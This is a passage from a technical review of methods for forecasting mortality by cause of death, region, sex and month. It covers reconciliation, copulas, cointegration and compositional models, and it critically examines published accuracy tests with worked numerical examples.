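| Constant, independent death rates | 10.6% | 89.4% |
| None of them die of B within the year | 10.0% | 90.0% |

All four assumptions fit the recorded deaths equally well. Deaths from A and B add up to total deaths under each of them, so checking additivity doesn't show which assumption is right.

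Alai and colleagues proposed the multinomial model, in which each person alive at the start of a year either survives or dies of one of several causes. The probabilities of these outcomes sum to one. For each cause and age group, the log of the ratio of the probability of dying from that cause to the probability of surviving follows a straight line over time. To eliminate a cause, they rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. For example, eliminating a cause with probability 0.1 raises a survival probability of 0.8 to 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or 88.9%.

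The traditional method removes the cause's death rate and leaves the other rates unchanged, which gives the third row. Alai and colleagues proved that their multinomial model always gives lower survival than the traditional method if death rates are constant within the year. The difference comes from working in whole years. People who would have died of A would do so about halfway through the year on average, after surviving half a year of exposure to B. The multinomial model gives them the same chance of dying of B as everyone else, 11.1%, while the traditional method gives them about 5.6%. The two methods would nearly agree with monthly steps, so the multinomial result is not evidence that the causes are related.

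For French women in 2008, the model implies that eliminating cancer would add 3.43 years to life expectancy at birth and 2.21 years at age 65. The gain has grown over time as other causes have declined. Alai and colleagues limited their forecasts to ten years because the parameter estimates were very uncertain, and they did not test the forecasts against later deaths.

### Copulas and long-run relationships

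In 2019, Li and Lu modelled the dependence between competing causes with a copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one. In such models, each person has a potential time of death from every cause and dies at the earliest of these times. Li and Lu's copula was hierarchical, so causes in the same group could be more closely related than causes in different groups. In the table above, independence gives 89.4% survival, and stronger positive dependence lowers it towards 80%.

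Each person dies only once, so there is no record of when someone who died of heart disease would have died of cancer. Researchers therefore cannot estimate the strength of the dependence without further assumptions. This makes copulas more useful for showing how much a cause-elimination result depends on those assumptions than for finding the right answer. The joint model of seven US causes described in the previous section also uses a copula, but for the yearly shocks to the causes' time indices. Those shocks can be estimated for every cause in every year, so the researchers could compare four types of copula. In the best-fitting type, extreme upward shocks tend to occur together.

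Cointegration models describe trends instead of individual lifetimes. Several series are cointegrated if each wanders without returning to a fixed level, but some weighted combination of them does return to one. In the example, log A falls by 0.03 a year and log B rises by 0.01, so log A + 3 log B has no trend. If this combination also returns to its average after random shocks, A and B are cointegrated. An error correction model then forecasts each cause partly from how far the combination is from that average.

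In papers from 2015 and 2016, Arnold and Sherris studied five groups of causes of death within several countries and found at least one long-run relationship between the causes (recounted in Arnold and Glushko, 2023, *Forecasting Cause-Specific Mortality Rates Using the Insights from the Cointegration Analysis*). An earlier paper of theirs had reported that a model with such relationships forecast better than methods that ignore dependence between causes.

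Arnold and Glushko instead compared the same cause in different countries, using data for 1952 to 2014 from France, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, and England and Wales. Mortality from a given cause was cointegrated in many pairs of countries, but not in some others, even though the countries are similar. Where it was cointegrated, the Li-Lee model, which gives related populations a common trend, mostly produced more accurate forecasts than separate Lee-Carter models. This supports using data from other countries to forecast mortality from a cause, but it does not show how one cause affects another.

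Forecasts can satisfy a long-run relationship between log rates without adding up, and reconciling them can break that relationship. The base forecasts of 274 for A and 611 for B keep log A + 3 log B at today's value. Reconciliation changes them to 269 and 532, but with A at 269, B would have to be about 615 to keep the sum at that value.

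## Reconciling mortality across regions, sexes and months

A country's deaths are the sum of the deaths in its regions, but its death rate is an average of the regional rates, weighted by population. In the earlier example, a region of 1 million people has 800 deaths per 100,000 and a region of 3 million has 1,200, so the national rate is 1,100. If the first region grows to 2 million people and neither regional rate changes, the national rate falls to 1,040. A forecaster who predicts both regional rates perfectly but keeps today's weights will overestimate the national rate by 60. Forecasting by region or sex therefore requires a forecast of the weights too, while forecasting by cause does not, because all causes share one exposure.

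### Exposure shares in the summing matrix

Write D(i), E(i) and R(i) for the deaths, exposure and death rate in region i, and E for the national exposure. The national rate is

R = Σ D(i) ÷ E = Σ [E(i) ÷ E] × R(i)

For two regions with exposure shares w₁ and w₂, the summing matrix becomes

S = [w₁ w₂; 1 0; 0 1]

The first row of S now contains shares instead of ones. The reconciliation formula stays the same, but S changes every year, so the forecaster has to predict it. If the forecast of w₁ is too high by 0.1 and that of w₂ too low by 0.1, the national rate is wrong by a tenth of the difference between the two regional rates. Errors in the shares therefore matter little when regions have similar mortality.

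Data by cause and region need both weighted-average rows and sum rows, because the national death rate from cause A is a weighted average of its regional rates, while the all-cause rate in one region is the sum of that region's rates by cause.

Using shares also changes which forecasts move most. Suppose the regional forecasts are 800 and 1,200, the shares are a quarter and three quarters, and a separate national forecast is 1,060. The weighted average of the regional forecasts is 1,100, which leaves a gap of 40. Equal-weight reconciliation raises the national rate by 25 and lowers the regional rates by 6 and 18. In general, the national rate moves by 1 ÷ (1 + Σ w(i)²) of the gap, where w(i) is the share of region i. With 47 regions of equal size, that is 98%, so equal weights nearly discard the separate national forecast. For a total divided into 11 causes, the fraction was only a twelfth,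 so the total stayed close to its original forecast.

### Infant mortality in Australia

*Reconciling forecasts of infant mortality rates at national and sub-national levels* (Shang, 2016) tested exposure shares on Australian data for 1933 to 2003. The hierarchy has 27 series: the national rate, two sexes, eight states and territories, and the 16 combinations of sex and state. Shang used an automatic procedure to choose an ARIMA model for each rate, and calculated the shares from ARIMA forecasts of the logarithms of the exposures.

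The first models used data up to 1983 and forecast the next 20 years. Shang then added one year of data at a time, which gave 20 forecasts one year ahead but only one forecast 20 years ahead. This table shows the RMSE averaged over all 20 horizons, in deaths per 1,000:

| Forecasts | Australia | By sex | By state | By state and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, unreconciled | 0.78 | 0.82 | 4.77 | 5.63 |
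| Bottom-up | 1.28 | 1.29 | 5.36 | 5.63 |
| Equal weights | 0.66 | 0.69 | 3.89 | 4.16 |
| Variance weights | 0.87 | 0.89 | 3.17 | 3.45 |

Equal weights reduced the error at every level, by 15% to 26%. Variance weights reduced the error for the states by 34% compared with the separate forecasts, but raised the national error by 12%. Bottom-up forecasting was the worst method nationally.

All the methods predicted too many deaths on average, because infant mortality fell faster than its past trend implied. The separate national forecast was too high by 0.55 per 1,000, and the bottom-up forecast by 1.11. The bottom-up error was larger because the parts together implied a slower decline than the total did, as usually happens in forecasts by cause of death.

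Most of the large improvement for the states probably came from correcting erratic forecasts for one or two small populations. The average gives the Northern Territory as much weight as New South Wales, although the territory has far fewer births and much noisier rates. When Shang compared the 20-year forecasts before and after equal-weight reconciliation, the only visible difference at state level was for the Northern Territory. Reconciliation is therefore useful to health planners in Darwin but makes little difference to those in Sydney.

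Shang also repeated the test using the actual exposure shares, which no forecaster could have known. The mean absolute error of the national bottom-up forecast fell from 1.19 to 0.94 per 1,000, compared with 0.69 for the separate national forecast. Errors in the shares therefore explain about half of bottom-up's disadvantage. With equal weights, the national error fell from 0.59 to 0.43. Using the actual shares made no difference one year ahead but mattered more at longer horizons. It hardly changed the errors for individual states.

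### Japanese prefectures

Shang and Hyndman applied the same idea to death rates at every age from 0 to 100 and over, in the 168 Japanese series described earlier. Their forecasting model extends Lee-Carter by smoothing the log death rates across ages and using enough age patterns to explain 90% of the variation, each with its own time index. The data cover 1975 to 2013. Shang and Hyndman first fitted the models to the years up to 2003, then added one year at a time, as in the earlier test, and forecast up to ten years ahead.

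The table gives the RMSE in deaths per 100,000, averaged over the ten horizons. All ages count equally, so the oldest, which have by far the highest rates, dominate the results.

| Forecasts | Japan | By sex | By region | By region and sex | By prefecture | By prefecture and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, unreconciled | 852 | 888 | 848 | 977 | 943 | 1,330 |
| Bottom-up | 570 | 729 | 693 | 914 | 858 | 1,330 |
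| Reconciled from all levels | 669 | 834 | 750 | 982 | 901 | 1,380 |

(For the last row, the paper describes variance weights but leaves them out of its final formula.)

This time bottom-up forecasting was the most accurate, with a third less error than the separate national forecast. Reconciliation from all levels also improved the national forecast, by 21%, but it made the most detailed forecasts 4% worse. The separate national forecast deteriorated quickly, from an RMSE of 468 one year ahead to 1,135 after ten years, while the RMSE for prefectures by sex hardly changed, from 1,300 to 1,331. The weights stayed the same at every horizon, so the national forecast kept its influence on the prefecture forecasts as it became less reliable, which probably explains why reconciliation made the detailed forecasts worse. For prefectures by sex, reconciliation reduced the error in the first two years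 and increased it from the third year on.

If the bottom-up forecasts again implied a slower decline, and mortality among the oldest Japanese fell more slowly than before, that would explain why the method was more accurate than the others in Japan but less accurate in Australia. Shang and Hyndman report the size of the errors but not their direction, so this is a guess. The test period also includes the tsunami of March 2011, which caused a sharp rise in death rates in Miyagi and Iwate prefectures that no method could have predicted.

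The Japanese shares have a weakness of their own. Each of the 94 bottom-level series needs its share of five larger populations, such as its region and the whole country, which makes about 470 shares at each age. Shang and Hyndman forecast every share with a separate ARIMA model, and nothing in this procedure makes the shares add up to one. If the 94 national shares added up to 1.01, a bottom-up forecast of the national rate would be 1% too high even with perfect forecasts for every prefecture. Rescaling the shares would remove this error. (Both studies also constructed forecast intervals, and in Australia the unreconciled intervals did better overall.)

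### Rates for US states

Li and Hyndman (2021), in *Assessing mortality inequality in the US*, used a similar summing matrix for US states. They forecast each state's death rates independently with established mortality models, using data from 1969 to 2017, and reconciled the forecasts with both bottom-up forecasting and MinT. They project that, up to 2027, the differences between states will persist and the decline in mortality will slow.

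Girolimetto and colleagues later tested this method on US men in nine groups of states and found almost no effect on accuracy. Compared with separate Lee-Carter forecasts, the typical error was 0.3% lower for the nine groups and 1.5% higher for the country. These groups are large, so their data contain little of the noise that reconciliation removed in the Northern Territory. The forecasts being combined also all came from the same kind of model, so they probably shared many errors.

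Reconciling rates alone also does not produce coherent forecasts of deaths or population. Li (2020), in *Examining the Oldest-Old Mortality in the U.S*, addressed this by applying MinT separately to deaths and exposures, then dividing deaths by exposures. Both are counts that add up exactly, so summing matrices of ones and zeros are enough. The resulting national rate is the correct weighted average of the state rates, with weights that sum to one.

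Li applied this to people aged 80 and over in the 50 states and the District of Columbia, using data from 1990 to 2017. The deaths alone form 2,247 series, so W has about 2.5 million values, and 28 years of data provide at most 27 one-year errors per series. Even with Li's shrinkage, the estimated correlations can't have been very reliable. In 2017, death rates at these ages ranged from 7.99% in the District of Columbia to 10.98% in Indiana. The forecasts for 2027 range from 7.38% in the District of Columbia to 10.83% in Ohio, a slightly wider gap. Li did not test the method on held-out years.

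Reconciling deaths and exposures separately ignores the connection between their forecast errors. If more old people move to Florida than expected, both its exposure and its deaths will exceed the forecasts. The method also can't use direct forecasts of the death rate, which Lee-Carter and most other mortality models produce.

### Reconciling deaths, exposures and rates together

Girolimetto and colleagues propose non-linear reconciliation, which uses base forecasts of deaths, exposures and rates for every area. It minimises the same weighted distance as before. The reconciled deaths and exposures must each add up to their national totals, and in every area the rate must equal deaths divided by exposure.

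Because of the division, no formula gives the reconciled forecasts in one step. The direction of the adjustment depends on the slope of the constraints at the reconciled forecasts, which the forecaster doesn't know yet. A computer therefore starts from the base forecasts, replaces the curved constraints with straight-line approximations, solves the easier problem, and repeats from the solution until the forecasts stop changing.

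In an invented example with one area, the base forecasts of deaths and exposure imply a death rate of 1,200 per 100,000, but a Lee-Carter model forecasts 1,100. The errors are uncorrelated.

| | Base forecast | Standard error | Reconciled forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 12,000 | 360 | 11,616 |
| Exposure (person-years) | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,003,431 |
| Death rate per 100,000 | 1,100 | 44 | 1,158 |

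Reconciliation changes the rate by 5%, deaths by 3% and exposure by only 0.3%, because the exposure forecast is the most reliable in percentage terms. The method needs no separate forecast of the exposure shares, since they are calculated from the reconciled exposures.

### Why curvature removes the guarantee

The guarantee for sums depends on the adjustment being perpendicular to the plane of coherent values. With a ratio, the coherent values form a curved surface instead, and the adjustment is perpendicular only to the surface's tangent at the reconciled forecast. If the surface bends back towards the base forecast, an outcome far along the surface can be closer to the base forecast than to the reconciled one.

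Suppose the number of deaths is already known, and the units are chosen so that exposure times rate must equal 1. If the base forecasts of exposure and rate are both 1.5, the nearest coherent forecasts are both 1. The reconciled forecasts are closer to the true values than the base forecasts are whenever the true exposure is between 0.5 and 2. But if the true exposure is 3 and the true rate is 1/3, reconciliation raises the sum of squared errors from 3.6 to 4.4.

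Whether reconciliation helps also depends on which side of the curve the base forecasts lie. If both are 0.5, the nearest coherent forecasts are again 1 and 1, but the curve now bends away from the base forecasts, so reconciliation helps whatever the outcome.

Girolimetto and colleagues prove more generally that reconciliation reduces the error whenever the true outcome lies within a certain ball around the reconciled forecast. The ball is larger when the surface is flatter and when the base forecast is further from the surface. In the example, base forecasts of 1.05 for both would be closer to the surface and would shrink the safe range for the true exposure to between 0.8 and 1.25. That range is still wide compared with the errors in most population forecasts, so curvature is unlikely to cause much harm in mortality forecasting.

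Their simulations support this. With a ratio as the constraint, the reconciled forecasts were closer to the truth than the base forecasts in more than 85% of cases under most conditions. The worst result, about 79%, occurred when the base forecasts already nearly satisfied the constraint but were biased in a direction where the surface curves strongly.

Linear reconciliation keeps unbiased forecasts unbiased, but projecting onto a curved surface may introduce bias. The theorem that MinT gives the smallest error variance relies on reconciliation preserving unbiasedness, and nobody has yet extended the theorem to ratios.

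### The test on US men

Girolimetto and colleagues tested the method on deaths of US men from 1969 to 2019, by age, in the country as a whole and in its nine census divisions, such as New England. Deaths, exposures and rates for these ten areas make 30 series at each age. The base forecasts came from Lee-Carter models for the rates and ARIMA models for deaths and exposures. The first models used data up to 1996, and the test produced 22 sets of forecasts one year ahead and 13 sets ten years ahead.

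The table shows the RMSE for death rates relative to the Lee-Carter forecasts, averaged over the ten areas. According to the paper's formula, the figure for each longer horizon averages over all the years up to that horizon.

| Method | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Hyndman's method | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Bottom-up | 0.498 | 0.800 | 1.003 |
| Non-linear, equal weights | 0.478 | 0.761 | 0.956 |
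| Non-linear, variance weights | 0.477 | 0.752 | 0.938 |
| Non-linear, shrinkage | 0.477 | 0.743 | 0.923 |

Non-linear reconciliation with shrinkage reduced the one-year error by 52%, but little of that reduction came from reconciliation itself. The bottom-up method, which adds up the forecasts of deaths and exposures for the nine divisions and divides total deaths by total exposure, reduced the error by 50% on its own. Even within a single division, where there is nothing to add up, replacing the Lee-Carter rate with the ratio of forecast deaths to forecast exposure reduced the error by 49%.

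The Lee-Carter forecasts probably started from the wrong level. The model's fitted rate for the latest year can differ noticeably from the recorded rate, because one time index can't match every age exactly. ARIMA forecasts of deaths and exposures usually start close to the latest counts. Demographers can avoid the mismatch in Lee-Carter by starting its forecasts from the latest recorded rates, which would have made the method much harder to beat one year ahead.

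The results for longer horizons are better evidence for reconciliation. At ten years, the ratio was no more accurate than Lee-Carter, but reconciling the two reduced the error by about 8% compared with either one. Averaging works best when two forecasts are similarly accurate but make different errors. The starting level also matters less over ten years because errors in the trend have had time to grow. Reconciliation improved the forecasts of deaths and exposures themselves by only 1% to 2%.

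The choice of weights mattered more in a second test on Australian unemployment, another rate calculated as a ratio of two counts. For forecasts up to 24 months ahead, equal weights raised the average error across all series by 9% and shrinkage raised it by 1%, while variance weights reduced it by 2%.

### Reconciling months with years

Deaths also add up across months to the annual total. Monthly counts appear sooner than annual rates, so they can improve a forecast for the current year, but they are noisier and have a strong seasonal pattern. Separate models for annual and monthly data will produce two different forecasts of the same year.

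*Dynamic Mortality Forecasting via Mixed-Frequency State-Space Models* (Li, Zhou and Pitt, 2026) compared two ways of combining annual and monthly data, using US data for ages 20 to 90 from 1999 to 2019. (The first author is Runze Li; the work on US states is by Han Li.) The simpler way fits one Lee-Carter model to annual death rates and another to monthly deaths divided by the population at the start of the year, then reconciles the two forecasts. At each age, the hierarchy has 13 series: the annual total and the 12 months. Reconciliation adjusts the forecast deaths, and dividing the reconciled annual total by forecast exposure gives the annual rate.

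Li and colleagues used a diagonal W with two variances, one for the annual total and one shared by all 12 months. Suppose the standard error is 600 deaths for the year and 100 for each month. The annual variance is then 360,000 and the monthly variances add up to 120,000, so the annual forecast is adjusted by three quarters of any gap between it and the sum of the monthly forecasts. But this treats the monthly errors as independent. If mortality is higher than expected all year, the errors have the same sign and don't cancel. If they were perfectly correlated, the standard error of the 12-month sum would be 1,200 instead of 346, and reconciliation would give the monthly forecasts far too much weight.

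The more elaborate way is a joint model with a single monthly time index. Its 12-month average determines the annual rates, and its monthly values determine the monthly deaths. Li and colleagues estimated the whole model at once, so both the annual and the monthly data inform the index. When a new month of data arrives, the Kalman filter, a standard algorithm, updates the index without refitting the model. The model still produces two annual forecasts, one direct and one summed from the monthly forecasts, and reconciliation can combine these as well.

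They tested both approaches on death rates for 2015 to 2019. The table shows the mean absolute percentage error of forecasts made at the end of February. The first column is for the year already under way.

| Forecasts | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, annual | 5.16 | 6.03 | 7.09 | 8.00 | 9.00 |
| Separate models, sum of months | 5.43 | 6.42 | 6.94 | 7.29 | 7.59 |
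| Separate models, reconciled | 5.01 | 5.77 | 6.41 | 6.91 | 7.28 |
| Joint model, annual | 5.13 | 5.81 | 6.70 | 7.80 | 8.21 |
| Joint model, sum of months | 5.17 | 5.96 | 6.09 | 6.60 | 6.78 |
| Joint model, reconciled | 5.02 | 5.82 | 6.27 | 7.18 | 7.53 |

For the separate models, the reconciled forecasts had between 3% and 8% less error than the better of the two original forecasts at every horizon. For the joint model, reconciliation helped slightly in the first year, but from the third year on it was worse than adding up the monthly forecasts, by 11% at five years. The joint model's two forecasts come from the same index, so they share many errors, and averaging them mainly makes the better one less accurate.

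Li and colleagues prefer the joint model overall, but in these forecasts reconciling two simple models was slightly more accurate for the first two years. After that, the joint model's sum of months was more accurate. The test covers only five target years, and the models behind the five-year forecast for 2015 used just 12 years of data, from 1999 to 2010. US annual death rates go back to 1933, and a longer record might have helped the annual model.

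For the current year, reconciliation became harmful as the months passed:

| Forecasts for the current year | End of February | End of June | End of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, annual | 5.16 | 5.16 | 5.16 |
| Separate models, sum of months | 5.43 | 4.02 | 2.39 |
| Separate models, reconciled | 5.01 | 4.45 | 3.74 |
| Joint model, sum of months | 5.17 | 3.82 | 2.34 |
| Joint model, reconciled | 5.02 | 4.23 | 3.28 |

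By the end of October, ten of the 12 monthly figures are recorded deaths and only two are forecasts, so the sum of the months is very accurate. Reconciliation raised the error of this sum by 56% for the separate models and by 40% for the joint model, by moving it towards the much less accurate direct annual forecast. With separate models, the direct annual forecast is made before the year begins. The joint model updates its direct annual forecast every month, but the error of that forecast was still 5.10% at the end of October. Li and colleagues estimated the weights from forecasts made before the start of each year and used the same values in every month, so the weights did not reflect how much of the year was already known.

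A forecaster could fix this by setting the error variance of every recorded month to zero. With the standard errors from the earlier example, the monthly variances would then add up to 20,000 at the end of October instead of 120,000. The annual forecast would absorb 95% of the gap, and reconciliation would leave the recorded months unchanged.

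## Models whose cause-specific forecasts add up by construction

Reconciliation adjusts separate forecasts so that they add up. The main alternative is to fit one model whose forecasts for the causes always sum to its forecast for all deaths. The simplest version forecasts the total death rate and each cause's share of it, then multiplies the total by each share.

In the example, the logarithm of the ratio A/B has fallen by 0.04 a year, from 0.8 twenty years ago to 0 today. If this continues for another 20 years, it will reach −0.8, which gives A 31% of deaths and B 69%. Multiplying these shares by the extrapolated total of 757 gives about 235 deaths per 100,000 from A and 523 from B, the same result as top-down forecasting with forecast shares. The forecasts add up because the forecaster has extrapolated only the total and the ratio, but this doesn't make the trend in the total any more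 likely to continue.

### Forecasting the distribution of deaths

A more ambitious approach forecasts how deaths are divided among all ages and causes at once. Oeppen introduced it in 2008 with Japanese data. It starts from a life table, which follows an imaginary group of newborns, usually 100,000, as if one year's death rates applied throughout their lives. Everyone dies eventually, so the deaths in the table always sum to the starting number, and only their distribution across ages and causes changes from year to year. The forecaster divides the life-table deaths at each age among the causes in the same proportions as the deaths recorded that year.

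Statisticians call a set of positive numbers with a fixed sum a composition. Extrapolating each number separately would break the fixed sum, so compositional data analysis works with ratios instead. Kjærgaard, Ergemen and colleagues (2019), in *Forecasting Causes of Death using Compositional Data Analysis*, describe Oeppen's model, which with a single time index amounts to

log[d(x,i,t) ÷ g(t)] = a(x,i) + b(x,i)k(t) + error

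Here d(x,i,t) is the number of life-table deaths at age x from cause i in year t, and g(t) is the geometric mean of all these numbers in that year. This is the Lee-Carter model with log ratios in place of log rates. The forecaster extrapolates k(t), takes exponentials to get positive numbers, and rescales them to sum to 100,000.

An invented life table of 100 people, with two causes and two age groups, shows the calculation. The log ratios are in brackets, and the forecast repeats their change over the past 20 years.

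| Deaths | 20 years ago | Today | 20 years from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, before age 80 | 30 (0.28) | 20 (−0.11) | 12.4 (−0.49) |
| Other causes, before age 80 | 10 (−0.82) | 10 (−0.80) | 9.3 (−0.78) |
| Heart disease, from age 80 | 35 (0.44) | 35 (0.45) | 32.6 (0.47) |
| Other causes, from age 80 | 25 (0.10) | 35 (0.45) | 45.7 (0.81) |

Repeating the change in log ratios is the same as repeating each number's percentage change and then rescaling the results to add up to 100. Without rescaling, the forecasts would be 13.3, 10, 35 and 49, which add up to 107.3. Rescaling lowers all of them by 7%, so deaths from other causes before age 80 fall slightly, although they had not changed in the past. Deaths removed from one cell of the table must be added to others. Kjærgaard and colleagues consider this a main advantage of the method because it includes the net effect of competing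 risks. But the method can't show what the people saved from heart disease would have died of.

Wilmoth's result that forecasts by cause are more pessimistic is also weaker under this method. *Compositional data analysis for modelling and forecasting mortality using the α-transformation* (2025) reports Oeppen's finding that compositional forecasts by age and cause are not necessarily more pessimistic than those by age alone. In the invented life table, the method forecasts 21.6 deaths before age 80 when applied to age alone and 21.7 when the causes are separate. Before rescaling, separating the causes raises the forecast of early deaths by 3.7%, the effect Wilmoth described, and that of late deaths by 2.9%. Because both rise, rescaling removes most of the increase in early deaths, which may explain Oeppen's finding.

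A compositional model by cause is internally coherent, but its forecast would still differ slightly from a separate compositional forecast of all deaths.

### A test on cancer deaths

Kjærgaard and colleagues compared Oeppen's model with two extensions of it and with separate Lee-Carter models. Oeppen's model gives every cell of the table equal weight, so infectious diseases count as much as cancer, and splitting cancer into two causes would double its influence on the time index. The first extension, a two-step model, weights each cell by its average number of deaths and gives recent years more weight. It then adds a second time index for each cause to capture movements the common index misses. The second extension gives each cause its own index from the start and links the indices through long-run relationships.

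They used data from 1955 to 2008 for France and from 1958 to 2014 for the Netherlands, at ages 25 and over. They held back the last 20 years, then the last 19, and so on down to ten, and averaged the errors. The table shows the RMSE for cancer in life-table deaths:

| Model | French women | French men | Dutch women | Dutch men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oeppen's model | 105 | 292 | 140 | 317 |
| Two-step model | 91 | 217 | 169 | 259 |
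| Linked indices by cause | 115 | 369 | 108 | 392 |
| Separate Lee-Carter models | 100 | 264 | 154 | 484 |

Oeppen's original model was more accurate than Lee-Carter in the Netherlands but less accurate in France, so making the forecasts add up did not by itself make them more accurate. The two-step model was the most accurate for three of the four populations. With errors measured in death rates instead, it was also the most accurate for three, though not the same three. The exception was then French women, for whom Lee-Carter was the most accurate, with an error 20% lower.

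The test may have favored the two-step model. The weights on recent years depend on a parameter that Kjærgaard and colleagues chose by testing forecasts over a 15-year window in the same four populations. If those were the last 15 years, they chose the parameter using some of the data later used to evaluate the model. The test also covers only cancer, so it doesn't show whether any of these models would improve a forecast of total mortality.

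The model with linked indices did worse than Oeppen's for three of the four populations, although statistical tests had rejected the assumption that all causes share one trend. A false assumption can still be useful in forecasting if it keeps a model from fitting noise.

Forecasters also have to choose which distribution to forecast. Bergeron-Boucher and Kjærgaard (2022) tried three in *Mortality forecasts by age and cause of death*: all ages and causes together, as above; the ages at death within each cause; and the causes within each age group. Forecasting the causes within each age group was generally the most accurate. Forecasters can also easily combine the result with any forecast of all-cause mortality by multiplying the two.

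### When a cause has no deaths

A single cell with no deaths leaves every log ratio for that year undefined, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and the geometric mean becomes zero. Such cells are common with detailed causes. In England and Wales, for example, no man in his forties had cardiac arrest recorded as the underlying cause of death in 2004.

Kjærgaard and colleagues replaced each zero with half a death and found that this had no appreciable effect, but they worked with broad causes. *A Compositional Approach to Modelling Cause-specific Mortality with Zero Counts* (Dong, Shang and colleagues, 2025) split cardiovascular disease into ten or eleven causes and found the forecasts much more sensitive to the replacement value. For women in England and Wales, replacing zeros with a quarter of a death instead of half raised the RMSE by 24%. Both values are equally arbitrary,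 and their logarithms differ by 0.69.

Dong and colleagues avoid the logarithm by using a power:

(z^α − 1) ÷ α

As α approaches 0, this approaches log z, and when α is 1 it is just z − 1. For any α above 0, an empty cell gets the finite value −1/α, which is −2 if α is 0.5. They chose α by testing values on held-out years, which gave 0.1 for men and 0.8 for women in England and Wales, and 0.7 and 0.9 in the United States. (The published formulas first divide each cell by its geometric mean over the years, which is zero if the cell was ever empty, so this step must need some adjustment that the formulas leave out.)

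They then forecast 2013 to 2016 for England and Wales and 2012 to 2021 for the United States. Here is the RMSE in percentage points of all deaths:

| Method | England and Wales, men | England and Wales, women | US men | US women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log ratios, zeros omitted | 0.178 | 0.213 | 0.337 | 0.382 |
| Log ratios, zeros replaced by half a death | 0.189 | 0.260 | 0.348 | 0.428 |
| Power transformation, chosen α | 0.182 | 0.163 | 0.288 | 0.252 |
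| No transformation (α = 1) | 0.281 | 0.167 | 0.344 | 0.269 |

The power transformation reduced the error by 15% for US men and 34% for US women, compared with omitting the zeros. It made little difference for men in England and Wales. (The multinomial model of Alai and colleagues did far worse on US men, with an RMSE about seven times as high.)

Better handling of zeros may explain only part of the improvement. For women in both countries, using no transformation was nearly as good. The RMSE of plain shares depends mostly on the largest cells, especially "all other causes", and a value of α near 1 makes the model fit those cells more closely. Log ratios give small cells more weight, so they might score better on a measure based on percentage errors.

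### A Poisson total with random shares

Nigri and colleagues model death counts directly, which allows zeros. Their model has two parts. The total number of deaths at each age follows a Poisson distribution, whose mean is the exposure times the all-cause death rate. The model then divides those deaths among six causes using random shares. For each cause,

death rate from the cause = all-cause death rate × share of the cause

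The shares always sum to one, so the rates for the causes always sum to the all-cause rate.

If the shares were fixed, the counts by cause would follow a multinomial distribution, like repeated rolls of a loaded die. With 10,000 deaths and a share of 10%, a cause would typically vary by only 30 deaths around its average of 1,000. Real counts vary more than this because epidemics, treatments and coding habits change the shares themselves. The model draws the shares from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of positive numbers that sum to one. A parameter controls how tightly the shares cluster around their averages. With the value estimated for US men (about 545 in one version), the count in this example would typically vary by about 130 deaths instead of 30.

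Each cause has a score, which can be any number. To get the average shares, the model takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. For causes A and B, scores that differ by 0.8 give the shares of 31% and 69% in the earlier example.

The model has two versions. In the age-period version, the log of the total rate is an age effect plus a year effect, and each cause's score has its own age and year effects. The total and the shares have no parameters in common, so the causes don't affect the forecast of the total. This version is essentially top-down forecasting with forecast shares, but it also fully accounts for the uncertainty.

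In the Lee-Carter version, a single time index drives both the total and the shares, so the data by cause can affect the forecast of total mortality by changing the estimate of the index. The drawback is that every cause's score has to follow that same index.

### The 15-year test

Nigri and colleagues fitted both versions to data from 1989 onwards and forecast 2009 to 2023 for the United States and 2008 to 2022 for France. They compared them with separate Lee-Carter models and with a compositional model like Oeppen's. The table shows the RMSE for total mortality, followed by the average RMSE across the six causes:

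| Model | US women | US men | French women | French men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson total, Lee-Carter version | 0.0090 / 0.0049 | 0.0110 / 0.0047 | 0.0074 / 0.0025 | 0.0100 / 0.0034 |
| Poisson total, age-period version | 0.0208 / 0.0042 | 0.0199 / 0.0053 | 0.2826 / 0.0476 | 0.0324 / 0.0066 |
| Separate Lee-Carter models | 0.0134 / 0.0083 | 0.0179 / 0.0085 | 0.0094 / 0.0034 | 0.0129 / 0.0039 |
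| Compositional model | 0.1464 / 0.0031 | 0.1663 / 0.0054 | 0.1413 / 0.0029 | 0.1624 / 0.0061 |

The Lee-Carter version had the lowest error for total mortality in all four populations, 21% to 39% lower than that of separate Lee-Carter models. It also had the lowest average error across causes, except for US women, for whom the compositional model had the lowest. The paper's formulas use log rates, but the reported errors are probably in unlogged rates, so they would mostly reflect the oldest ages.

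The compositional model's reported errors for total mortality are weak evidence that compositional models forecast total mortality badly. The RMSE of a sum is never larger than the sum of its parts' RMSEs, provided all are on the same scale. For US women, the model's RMSEs for the six causes add up to 0.0187, but its reported RMSE for total mortality is 0.1464. The error was just as large in the years used to fit the model (0.1475), so a change in trend after 2008 doesn't explain it. Nigri and colleagues explain that the compositional model is designed for life-table deaths, not death rates. The comparison may have mixed the two.

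A more serious problem is that the winning model's time index, in the published equations, follows a random walk without drift. The central forecast of the index is therefore flat, so the model forecasts roughly no change in total mortality, or in the shares of the causes, for 15 years. This worked well for a period that ended with a pandemic, but it might have worked poorly for the 15 years before, when cardiovascular mortality was falling quickly. Nigri and colleagues did not include the obvious benchmark of holding every death rate at its latest value, so we can't tell how much of the model's success comes from its treatment of causes and how much from forecasting no change.

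They also fitted the models to data from 1979 onwards. The Lee-Carter version's error hardly changed, while the separate Lee-Carter model's error for US women tripled to 0.0406. The steeper trend in the older data may again explain part of this increase. But for US men, the separate model's error was even larger in the fitting period than in the test period, which suggests that the fit itself had failed. Both exercises forecast the same 15 years from a single cut-off, although the paper describes the test as rolling.

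For French women, the age-period version's error for total mortality was 38 times that of the Lee-Carter version. Its year effect continues the latest slope, which changes by a random step every year. The estimated standard deviation of these steps was about 0.06 for French women. Because each step changes the slope for all later years, the steps accumulate to a standard deviation of about 2.1 in the log death rate after 15 years. A death rate one standard deviation from the central forecast is then about eight times that forecast or an eighth of it. If the published forecasts are averages over simulated futures, a few with very high death rates could have pulled them far upwards. With the longer data, the estimated steps were smaller and the error fell to 0.1376.

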